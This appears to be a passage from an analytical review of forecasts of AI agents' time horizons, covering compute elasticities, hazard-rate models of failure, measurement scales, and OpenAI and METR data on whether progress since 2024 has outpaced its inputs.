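Ho and Whitfill divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs at OpenAI. In continuous terms, efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year (threefold), research compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending, and staff the other 0.33:

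λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

Like other versions of Sahal's ratio, this attributes all progress in algorithms to OpenAI's own inputs, even when the ideas came from universities. Ho and Whitfill think the true returns could be higher, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting it would lower the growth rate of inputs.

With an elasticity of 0.454, the combined exponent is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. This is close to the historical ratio of about 1 that Whitfill and colleagues use in their forecasts.

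Suppose compute grows 3.5-fold a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts historical growth in Whitfill and colleagues' data at three- to fourfold a year. Compute spending has recently grown at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 analysis reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. Multiplying it by 0.89 gives a horizon growth rate of 1.11 a year. The doubling time is 0.693/1.11 years, or about 7.5 months, which is close to METR's original trend.

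If the growth rate of compute halves, compute grows about 1.9-fold a year (roughly the square root of 3.5) and the horizon doubles every 15 months. The table also covers the case where developers keep training larger models but never improve their algorithms.

| Growth in compute | Horizon doubling time, with research | Horizon doubling time, with algorithms fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 5.8 months | 11 months |
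| 3.5-fold a year | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 9.8 months | 19 months |
| 1.9-fold a year | 15 months | 29 months |

With algorithms fixed, doubling the time horizon takes 2^(1/0.454), or about 4.6, times as much compute. When research also improves the algorithms, it takes 2^(1/0.89), or about 2.2, times as much. This 2.2-fold increase applies to compute for both training and experiments. The extra experiments make algorithms about 2.1 times as efficient, so effective compute still rises about 4.6-fold (2.2 × 2.1).

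These multiples apply to every doubling. Ten doublings would take a horizon from one hour to about 1,000 hours. That would require about 2,500 times as much compute with research included, or more than four million times as much if algorithms stayed fixed.

### What adding researchers changes

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers back into the model by replacing experimental compute, *E*, with *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where *L* is the number of researchers and α is labour's share of the research input. Compute then affects algorithms only in proportion to its own share, 1−α, though it still affects training directly. If α is a third, for example, a 1% rise in experimental compute alone raises research input by about two-thirds of a percent.

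The paper estimates that if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The cut would again be 50% if hiring slowed together with compute, which the paper considers plausible because the same investment pays for hiring and compute.

Whitfill and colleagues mistakenly give labour a share of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, but in that source 0.67 is compute's share. The mistake has little effect on the result. When compute grows 3.5-fold a year, we get a cut of 42% with labour's share at 0.67 and 47% with the correct 0.33.

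The difference is small because larger training runs account for about half of horizon growth in this model, and researchers don't influence that half. The main result would be off by much more if algorithms improved for reasons unrelated to a developer's compute. We also calculated the next table ourselves, starting each case from a doubling time of 7.5 months and then halving the growth rate of compute.

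| What improves algorithms | Cut in horizon growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 15 months |
| Compute and researchers, with labour's share at 0.33 | 47% | 14 months |
| Compute and researchers, with labour's share at 0.67 | 42% | 13 months |
| Nothing that depends on compute | 26% | 10 months |

In the last row, algorithms keep improving at their old rate whatever happens to compute. Slower compute growth would still noticeably slow the horizon's growth, because training runs would grow more slowly. The estimate of γ from the model families is enough to support this half of the effect, but the other half depends on the assumption about research.

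The rows with researchers also assume that labour grows by a steady factor of 1.6 a year. If AI systems start doing much of the research, the effective labour supply could grow far faster, and the compute slowdown would have a smaller effect than the table shows.

### Later estimates

For comparison, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability index for 179 models. They measured how the index rises with compute within three model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four models.

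The index rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues also found that the index predicts METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, through this formula:

*H* = e^(3.69 × index − 4.58)

Multiplying each slope by 3.69 gives a horizon elasticity. By our arithmetic, the three families have elasticities of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.44, averaging 0.62. The Llama 3.1 figure of 0.44 almost matches Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454, but they used the same family, so the agreement is not very informative. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the other two because it implies very fast algorithmic progress and they can't explain why the slope is so low.

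If the average is right, doubling the horizon with fixed algorithms takes about three times the compute, rather than 4.6 times. But the combined exponent would hardly change, because the historical growth in horizons is fixed, and attributing more of it to compute leaves less for algorithms. With an elasticity of 0.62, the same growth rates imply a λ/β of about 0.5, and the combined exponent is still about 0.9. This is a good reason to use the historical ratio directly in forecasts, since its two parts are very uncertain but their errors largely cancel out.

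Ho and colleagues themselves estimate algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, with a range from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold. Their estimate exceeds 3.5-fold despite their higher elasticity, partly because capabilities grew faster in their more recent data.

In the largest of the later studies, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression compares models while controlling for release date and developer, so they didn't need families of models trained with identical methods.

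They found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Between the first and last parts of the period, shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those parts are about 1.6 years apart, so we convert this to roughly 3.5-fold a year, the same as Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate.

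Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. This is weaker support for a compute-based model than it appears, because compute grew unusually fast between the models compared. GPT-4.5, the top model in the last period, had nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first. Leading developers' usual growth of four- or fivefold a year would have produced a far smaller increase in that time, which was under two years. With more typical growth in compute, algorithms would have accounted for a larger share.

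A power law in compute can describe the average of many models but still predict individual models poorly. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues also treat shared algorithmic progress as a separate factor that accumulates over time. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this progress comes from experimental compute. The regression can't show which view is right, because it includes only the compute used to train each released model, not the compute developers used for experiments.

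METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead includes both labour and compute as research inputs and gives labour a share of 12% to 35%. With shares in that range, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 46% to 49% in Whitfill and colleagues' extended model. The shares are educated guesses by the paper's author, Thomas Kwa, who also led METR's original time-horizon study. Most of his model's other parameters are educated guesses too.

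Kwa's model leaves out time horizons. In the AI Futures model, changing one assumption about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the horizon is too poorly defined to settle that assumption, and would rather directly measure how much AI speeds up research.

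## Why would time horizons follow a power law, and does the choice of yardstick matter?

The power law linking compute to time horizons was fitted to data, and the fit doesn't explain why the horizon should double each time compute rises by a fixed multiple. One possible reason is that a long task is a chain of steps, and an AI agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. If so, an agent that is half as likely to make a mistake at each step can complete about twice as many steps.

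### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest version of this idea in 2025. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent must get all of them right, and each step fails with probability *p*, whatever happened before it. The chance of finishing the task is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 50% horizon is the *n* that makes this equal to a half. When *p* is small, that is approximately:

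*n* ≈ 0.69 / *p*

The number 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Raising reliability per step from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate, so the horizon rises from about 34 steps to about 69.

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, the chance of failing at each moment is called the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The model only requires that an hour-long task be as risky as four 15-minute tasks in a row, with length measured in human working time, so the steps within a task don't have to be equal.

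The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after they reached 50%.

METR's early results fit the constant hazard model quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that models at the time succeeded on almost all tasks that took people under four minutes, but on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. A 59-minute half-life predicts success rates of 95% and 6% at those two lengths. Ord found that the constant hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable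 number instead of two.

Gus Hamilton later tested a more flexible curve that lets the hazard change during a task. An exponent of 1 would mean a constant hazard, and a lower exponent means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. For people the hazard falls faster, with an exponent of about 0.4. The table shows what each curve implies for a person or model with a one-hour horizon.

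| Length of task | Constant hazard | Hamilton's curve for AI | Hamilton's curve for people | METR's logistic curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 3% | 12% | 6% |

Assuming a constant hazard rate greatly underestimates success on long tasks, at least for people. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard rate would imply 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. METR's logistic curve fits the AI data slightly better than Hamilton's curve. The two differ most at very high reliability, and Hamilton's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as METR's.

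A falling hazard could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but the hazard is higher for some tasks than others. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution, the average success rate is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1.

If mixing is the whole explanation, halving the hazard on every task still doubles the horizon. If the hazard instead falls within each task, with an exponent of 0.6, halving it multiplies the horizon by about 3.2. The horizon is a power law in the failure rate in both cases, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on a constant hazard.

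### From failure rates to training data

Connecting failure rates to inputs requires explaining what makes *p* fall. Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, treats a task as a random selection from a large pool of subtasks, and *p* as the share of the pool that the agent can't yet do. Longer tasks include more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't do.

METR originally leaned towards a different explanation, that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out the individual steps. On most two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. This fits Sourbut's view better, because random slips would have produced a mix of successes and failures on nearly all of those tasks.

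Sourbut's best guess is that *p* falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, *D*:

*p* = *k* × *D*^(−*a*)

Putting this into the formula for the horizon gives:

*n* ≈ (0.69/*k*) × *D*^*a*

So the horizon is a power law in data with elasticity *a*. If *a* is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times the data. The real value may be higher. If developers expand a model and its training data in equal proportion, the data grows with the square root of compute, so Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454 for compute implies about 0.9 for data.

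Sourbut compares this to replacing Moore's law with Wright's law, because the forecast then depends on an input instead of the date. But this still doesn't explain why the power law holds, and it is still hard to separate the causes. The model also leaves out the gains from letting an AI reason for longer before it answers.

Unlike a general trend in compute, it predicts that practice on software should reduce failures on software and do little for unrelated work. METR's finding of much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight fits this prediction, though one comparison is hardly a test. A better test would need a measure of relevant data, which is getting harder to construct because developers now generate many practice problems for reinforcement learning. A problem with a checkable answer isn't equivalent to a page of web text.

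### Where the growth would stop

Some failures may have nothing to do with training. The instructions might be ambiguous, a tool might crash, or the agent might lack information that it has no way of getting. If these add a fixed failure rate *p*₀ to every step, then:

*n* ≈ 0.69 / (*p*₀ + *k* × *D*^(−*a*))

As data increases, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the horizon never exceeds 0.69/*p*₀. With one unavoidable failure in every 1,000 steps, the maximum is about 693 steps. In the table, avoidable failures start at 2% per step and *a* is 0.5.

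| Data, relative to the start | Horizon with no unavoidable failures | Horizon with *p*₀ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 steps | 33 steps |
| 4 | 69 | 63 |
| 16 | 138 | 115 |
| 64 | 277 | 198 |
| 256 | 554 | 308 |
| 1,024 | 1,109 | 426 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 693 |

The first row or two would look like an ordinary power law, just as a minimum production cost is hard to detect while a product's total cost is still far above it. The elasticity at any point is *a* times the avoidable share of failures, so it halves once avoidable and unavoidable failures are equally common. In this example, that happens when the horizon reaches half its maximum, so a forecaster who waited for clear evidence that the trend was bending would have little growth left to forecast.

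The flattening that Whitfill and colleagues found in their largest models could come from a ceiling or from a gradual fall in elasticity without one.

### Catching mistakes

In the model so far, one wrong step ruins the task, but people who notice a mistake usually go back and fix it. Suppose an agent detects every failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it, with the same chance of failure. A step then fails for good only if both attempts fail, which has probability *p*², so the horizon is about 0.69/*p*². At 98% reliability, the horizon rises from 34 steps to more than 1,700. The elasticity has doubled, so going from 98% to 99% now quadruples the horizon instead of doubling it.

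With a fixed number of retries, time horizons still follow a power law, but a steeper one. If better agents also retry more, the elasticity keeps rising and horizons grow faster than any power law. Error correction could also raise the ceiling on horizons, since some failures that training can't prevent, such as a crashed tool, are easy to fix once the agent notices them.

Detecting mistakes is probably the harder part. If the agent in the example misses a tenth of its mistakes, its horizon is about 290 steps instead of 1,700, because the missed mistakes account for most of the failures. Retries also don't help in Sourbut's model, where the agent fails because it doesn't know how to do the subtask. Ord suggested that people's better results on long tasks might come from correcting earlier mistakes, which would mean that AI agents could still improve in this way.

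### The same progress on two scales

Many studies of AI scaling report that accuracy on short questions rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. People sometimes cite this logarithmic relation as a reason more compute will soon stop being worth the money. In response, the post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues that most of the economic value is in long tasks, where small gains in accuracy compound.

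The post first described the compounding as exponential, but a commenter, nostalgebraist, corrected the algebra. If the accuracy of one step is *x*, success on *k* steps is *x*^*k*, which is a polynomial in *x*. But the length of the longest task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate is proportional to 1/log(1/*x*), which rises faster and faster as *x* approaches 1. In the table, each extra percentage point of accuracy requires ten times as much compute.

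| Compute, relative to the start | Accuracy on one step | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 14 steps |
| 10 | 96% | 17 |
| 100 | 97% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 69 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of accuracy, so the returns to compute look constant when measured by accuracy but improving when measured by the horizon. The first tenfold increase lengthens the horizon by only about a quarter, while the last doubles it. This pattern can't continue for long, because one more point would bring accuracy to 100% and make the horizon infinite.

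Gregory Lewis, a researcher, found a similar pattern in METR's own tasks. He compared models' horizons with the percentage of tasks they completed, and each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about six more percentage points. If a model's score rises in equal steps from 40% to 46%, 52% and 58%, its horizon doubles at each step, for example from one hour to two, four and eight.

### The argument over the logarithmic axis

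When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts showing accuracy rising in a nearly straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. Ord objected that such charts make poor returns look good, because each equal gain in accuracy takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Exponentially rising compute use is typical of brute force, and researchers got similar lines by running language models up to thousands of times per problem and keeping the best answer.

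Ord's main example was o3's result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1 and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Ord estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so this performance would take five years to become affordable. Costs fell faster than he estimated. By June 2025, less than a year after the earliest o1 results on the test came out, newer OpenAI models could match them for about a fiftieth of the cost.

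One reply to Ord was that Moore's law also depends on a hidden exponential input, since under Wright's law chips improve steadily only while total production grows exponentially. This is a fair point about inputs, but experience curves also use a logarithmic scale for the output, whereas OpenAI's charts showed plain percentages. If the percentages are what matters, a straight line on those charts means much poorer returns than a straight line on an experience curve.

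We can use time horizons to distinguish brute force from other uses of compute. Suppose an agent with a constant hazard and a one-hour horizon attempts a whole task many times, and a reliable checker picks out a successful attempt. Each extra hour of task length halves the chance that any one attempt succeeds, so the agent needs twice as many attempts. Its horizon is about 4.6 hours with 16 attempts, 5.5 with 32, and 6.5 with 64. The horizon therefore grows logarithmically with compute, whereas it followed a power law when training reduced *p*.

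Retrying a whole task is wasteful because an agent that fails on the last step has to redo all the earlier ones. Larger training runs have so far done better than retrying, multiplying the time horizon rather than adding a fixed number of minutes to it.

### Do any of these scales have real units?

Lewis doubts that either picture is the true one. A temperature rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, but no measure of AI capability has intervals that are equal in this way. A student who scores six out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who scores four. The intervals in a capability index, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, depend on the assumed shape of the curve linking ability to scores. Other reasonable curves would also fit and give different intervals.

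Capability is probably not proportional to time horizons, even though hours look like a more solid unit. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and Opus 4.6's at about 12, so if capability were proportional to hours, one minor upgrade would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential trend mostly reflects how long people take on harder tasks. The time someone needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability, so steady progress through harder tasks would look exponential when measured in hours.

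Changing the scale doesn't change how much compute an AI needs to complete a particular task, so most of this dispute is irrelevant to predicting when AI will manage a given eight-hour job. The scale matters for claims such as "AI progress is accelerating" or "returns to compute are diminishing", which people often make without naming a scale, even though they can be true on one scale and false on another.

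Even on one scale, the mix of tasks can affect the shape of the trend. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. Lewis points out that models' scores began to rise faster in 2024, at about the time they had finished the short set. If long tasks separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than short ones do, as they should when errors compound, some of the apparent speed-up came from the mix of tasks.

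Errors in the human timings threaten the growth rate less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would seem too short, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

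Time horizon estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the early 2026 version of its task suite. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so little was left to show where it would fail. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval for the model's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

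Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative because people care about them directly, but these measures don't follow time horizons closely. METR's studies of software developers have found effects on productivity ranging from about a 20% loss to a 20% gain, over a period when horizons grew from roughly one hour to five.

### How AI agents do on real research

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that probably favour AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR had already acknowledged. A computer can score every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong if the trend is similar outside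 these tasks, but showing that it is similar requires data from real work.

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed researchers' tasks without help, grouped by how long a person would have taken. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from those rates, made by assigning every task in a group the same mid-range length and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points.

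| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. In METR's data the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, but OpenAI's agents improved much more on long tasks than simply stretching the curve would predict. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, the shortest in the data.

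The technology writer Ramez Naam bases his case in *The Real World vs the Graphs* on the 80% horizon. He puts it at about 16 minutes using OpenAI's fuller data, after correcting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes using a similar chart from Google that covers a single period. Estimates in the style of METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates imply.

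The gap is less damaging than it looks. Naam's comparison figures come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on a capability index into horizons, not from direct measurements by METR. The human times may also measure different things. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and its own staff would alone reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. A constant gap would also leave the growth rate unchanged, and with a doubling time of seven months, a 33-fold difference is a delay of about three years.

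Slower growth would be a more serious problem for anyone extending METR's trend, but the measured growth depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. If 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then be very short and could barely grow while its 50% horizon grew quickly. Naam's correction is meant to remove such failures, and he reports that his conclusions hold with or without it. Still, it would be odd to conclude that agents hardly improved between March and October, when their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled.

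OpenAI's success rates could also be biased in either direction, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the gain. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will raise the success rate by choosing suitable tasks, while those who grow more ambitious will lower it.

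For its earlier January-to-July figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed some of the messiest work. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, so that success rate overstates what agents could do alone.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. In the November data, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader averages for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may come from task length,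 but Sourbut's model would predict differences even between tasks of equal length, since each kind of work has its own pool of subtasks.

METR has been moving its tests closer to this kind of work. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new AI tests for its researchers, but its staff considered none of the designs useful.

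## Has AI progress since 2024 outrun its inputs?

Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to a period when time horizons doubled about every seven months. Since 2024, time horizons have doubled in roughly half that time, while training compute, staff and spending have grown at about the same rates as before. Either AI developers now get more progress from the same growth in inputs, or some input outside those measures has grown very quickly.

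### How fast horizons have grown

METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old one. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

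The models hadn't changed, but the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so a modest change in the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

By spring this suite, too, was nearly too easy to measure the best models. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues switched to largely new and harder tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months.

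That is about 110 days, almost exactly the doubling time on METR's original suite for models released since 2024. Three sets of tasks have yielded doubling times of 109, 89 and 110 days, so the faster trend doesn't depend on one unusual set. They show no sign that the trend has sped up again since 2024.

It is less clear when the faster trend began. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

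### How much input growth would explain it?

We can use the combined exponent of 0.89 to calculate how fast compute should have needed to grow to produce the growth in the horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months means that the horizon grows about tenfold a year, a continuous rate of 2.31. Dividing that by 0.89 gives a continuous rate of 2.6 for compute, so compute would have to grow 13- to 14-fold a year. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves.

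| Trend | Doubling time | Yearly growth in horizon | Yearly growth in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original estimate | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 4-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17-fold | 24-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 13- to 14-fold |

Measured growth in training compute, research compute and spending has been much slower, at three- to fivefold a year. If Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI reported, and each dollar buys 30% more operations every year, its compute grows 5.2-fold a year. The fitted relation then implies a doubling time of 5.7 months.

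Staff numbers have grown more slowly still, roughly doubling each year at OpenAI. Revenue isn't an input, but it helps determine what developers can spend, and its growth has come closer to keeping pace with AI progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Todd attributes the latest acceleration to Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

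In Whitfill and colleagues' model, any progress that training compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have had to become about 40 times as efficient each year with the model's elasticity of 0.454, or about 10 times with the higher elasticity of 0.62. The same calculations gave 3.5 times and 1.7 times for the earlier period. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, reinforcement learning and letting a model reason for longer, some of which also use a lot of compute.

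### Could measurement error explain the speed-up?

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the way METR converts human time into difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

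The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes on the revised suite, and o1, which had one of 39 minutes. Any trend line that begins in 2023 or 2024 includes some of this easy growth. But the best models had reached about an hour by early 2025, and above 30 minutes Fithian's curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the easy stretch doesn't explain the rapid growth since then.

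Overestimated lengths for long tasks could provide one, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't rule this out, because most of the checks would miss a consistent error in long tasks.

Estimates for individual models are also quite noisy. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had jumped, while its 80% horizon lay almost on the straight line through earlier models. The two had previously grown together, so random error probably inflated the 50% figure.

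However, evidence from other tests suggests that the speed-up is not entirely an error. Epoch AI compared several possible trends for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including its own capability index and an index of mathematics tests. The data fit best when reasoning models had their own trend, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress on ordinary work may be slower, and Naam found much shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks.

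### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Reinforcement learning works best in programming and mathematics, because a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Developers of reasoning models at first used only a small part of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total.

Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while total training compute grows fourfold. Its share rises to 2.5% after one year, 6% after two, 16% after three and 39% after four. By the end of the fifth year it takes up nearly the whole budget, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. A developer can therefore get several years of rapid growth in one very productive input without any visible change in the growth rate of total compute.

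*METR Time Horizons* makes this argument about 2024 and 2025. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times longer than they would have been on the old trend, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress. According to the post, developers achieved this without raising compute costs any faster than before. On this account, progress outran total compute, but only while reinforcement learning caught up with the rest of training.

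Data from OpenAI fit this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI reported how well each of its models predicts text it hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But the time horizon on METR's January suite rose about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most of that progress must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, or from letting models reason for longer.

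The test text is a small sample, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into units, which can affect the scores. Toby Ord worries that, for reasons like these, the graph's shape is partly an artefact. If the shape is roughly correct, that is further reason to doubt that the fitted elasticity holds for reasoning models.

Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, draws a similar distinction. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier rather than to more research effort, with reinforcement learning as the example. In the Jones model, this would appear as a rise in the constant *c*. A new method can raise *c* quickly, but the growth of inputs doesn't help predict when another such method will arrive.

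### More compute per answer

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. This doesn't count as training compute, so a developer can lengthen a model's horizon without changing the measure that the fitted relation uses. If longer reasoning explains most of the growth since 2024, progress seems to have outrun compute only because researchers have left out the compute used to answer.

Ord argues that most of the recent gains come from letting models write longer answers, though Greenblatt disagrees. If Ord is right, the boost should be temporary, like the one from reinforcement learning. A developer can move quickly from short answers to very long ones, but each further increase in length adds to the cost of every task.

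The available evidence can't separate the effects of longer reasoning from those of better training, because developers introduced both together and reinforcement learning teaches models to use the extra time well. A fair test would compare old and new models with the same amount of compute per task. METR gives each model a large budget when it measures time horizons, which is sensible for measuring what the model can do but not how efficiently it does it.

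### The slowdown that forecasters expected

Both explanations predict that horizon growth will eventually return to roughly its old rate. In early 2026, the best guess in *METR Time Horizons* was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return fully to the seven-month trend in 2027. The post said reinforcement learning probably could not keep growing at its recent pace for much more than another year.

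The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The part of the prediction about 2027 could still be right.

A revival of pretraining may be one reason. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's scores began improving again with GPT-5.3. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large, and OpenAI's next internal model was better still. Pretraining seems to have sped up around when gains from reinforcement learning should have been slowing. The argument about reinforcement learning could therefore be correct and the forecast based on it still wrong, because the forecast assumed that nothing else would improve faster.

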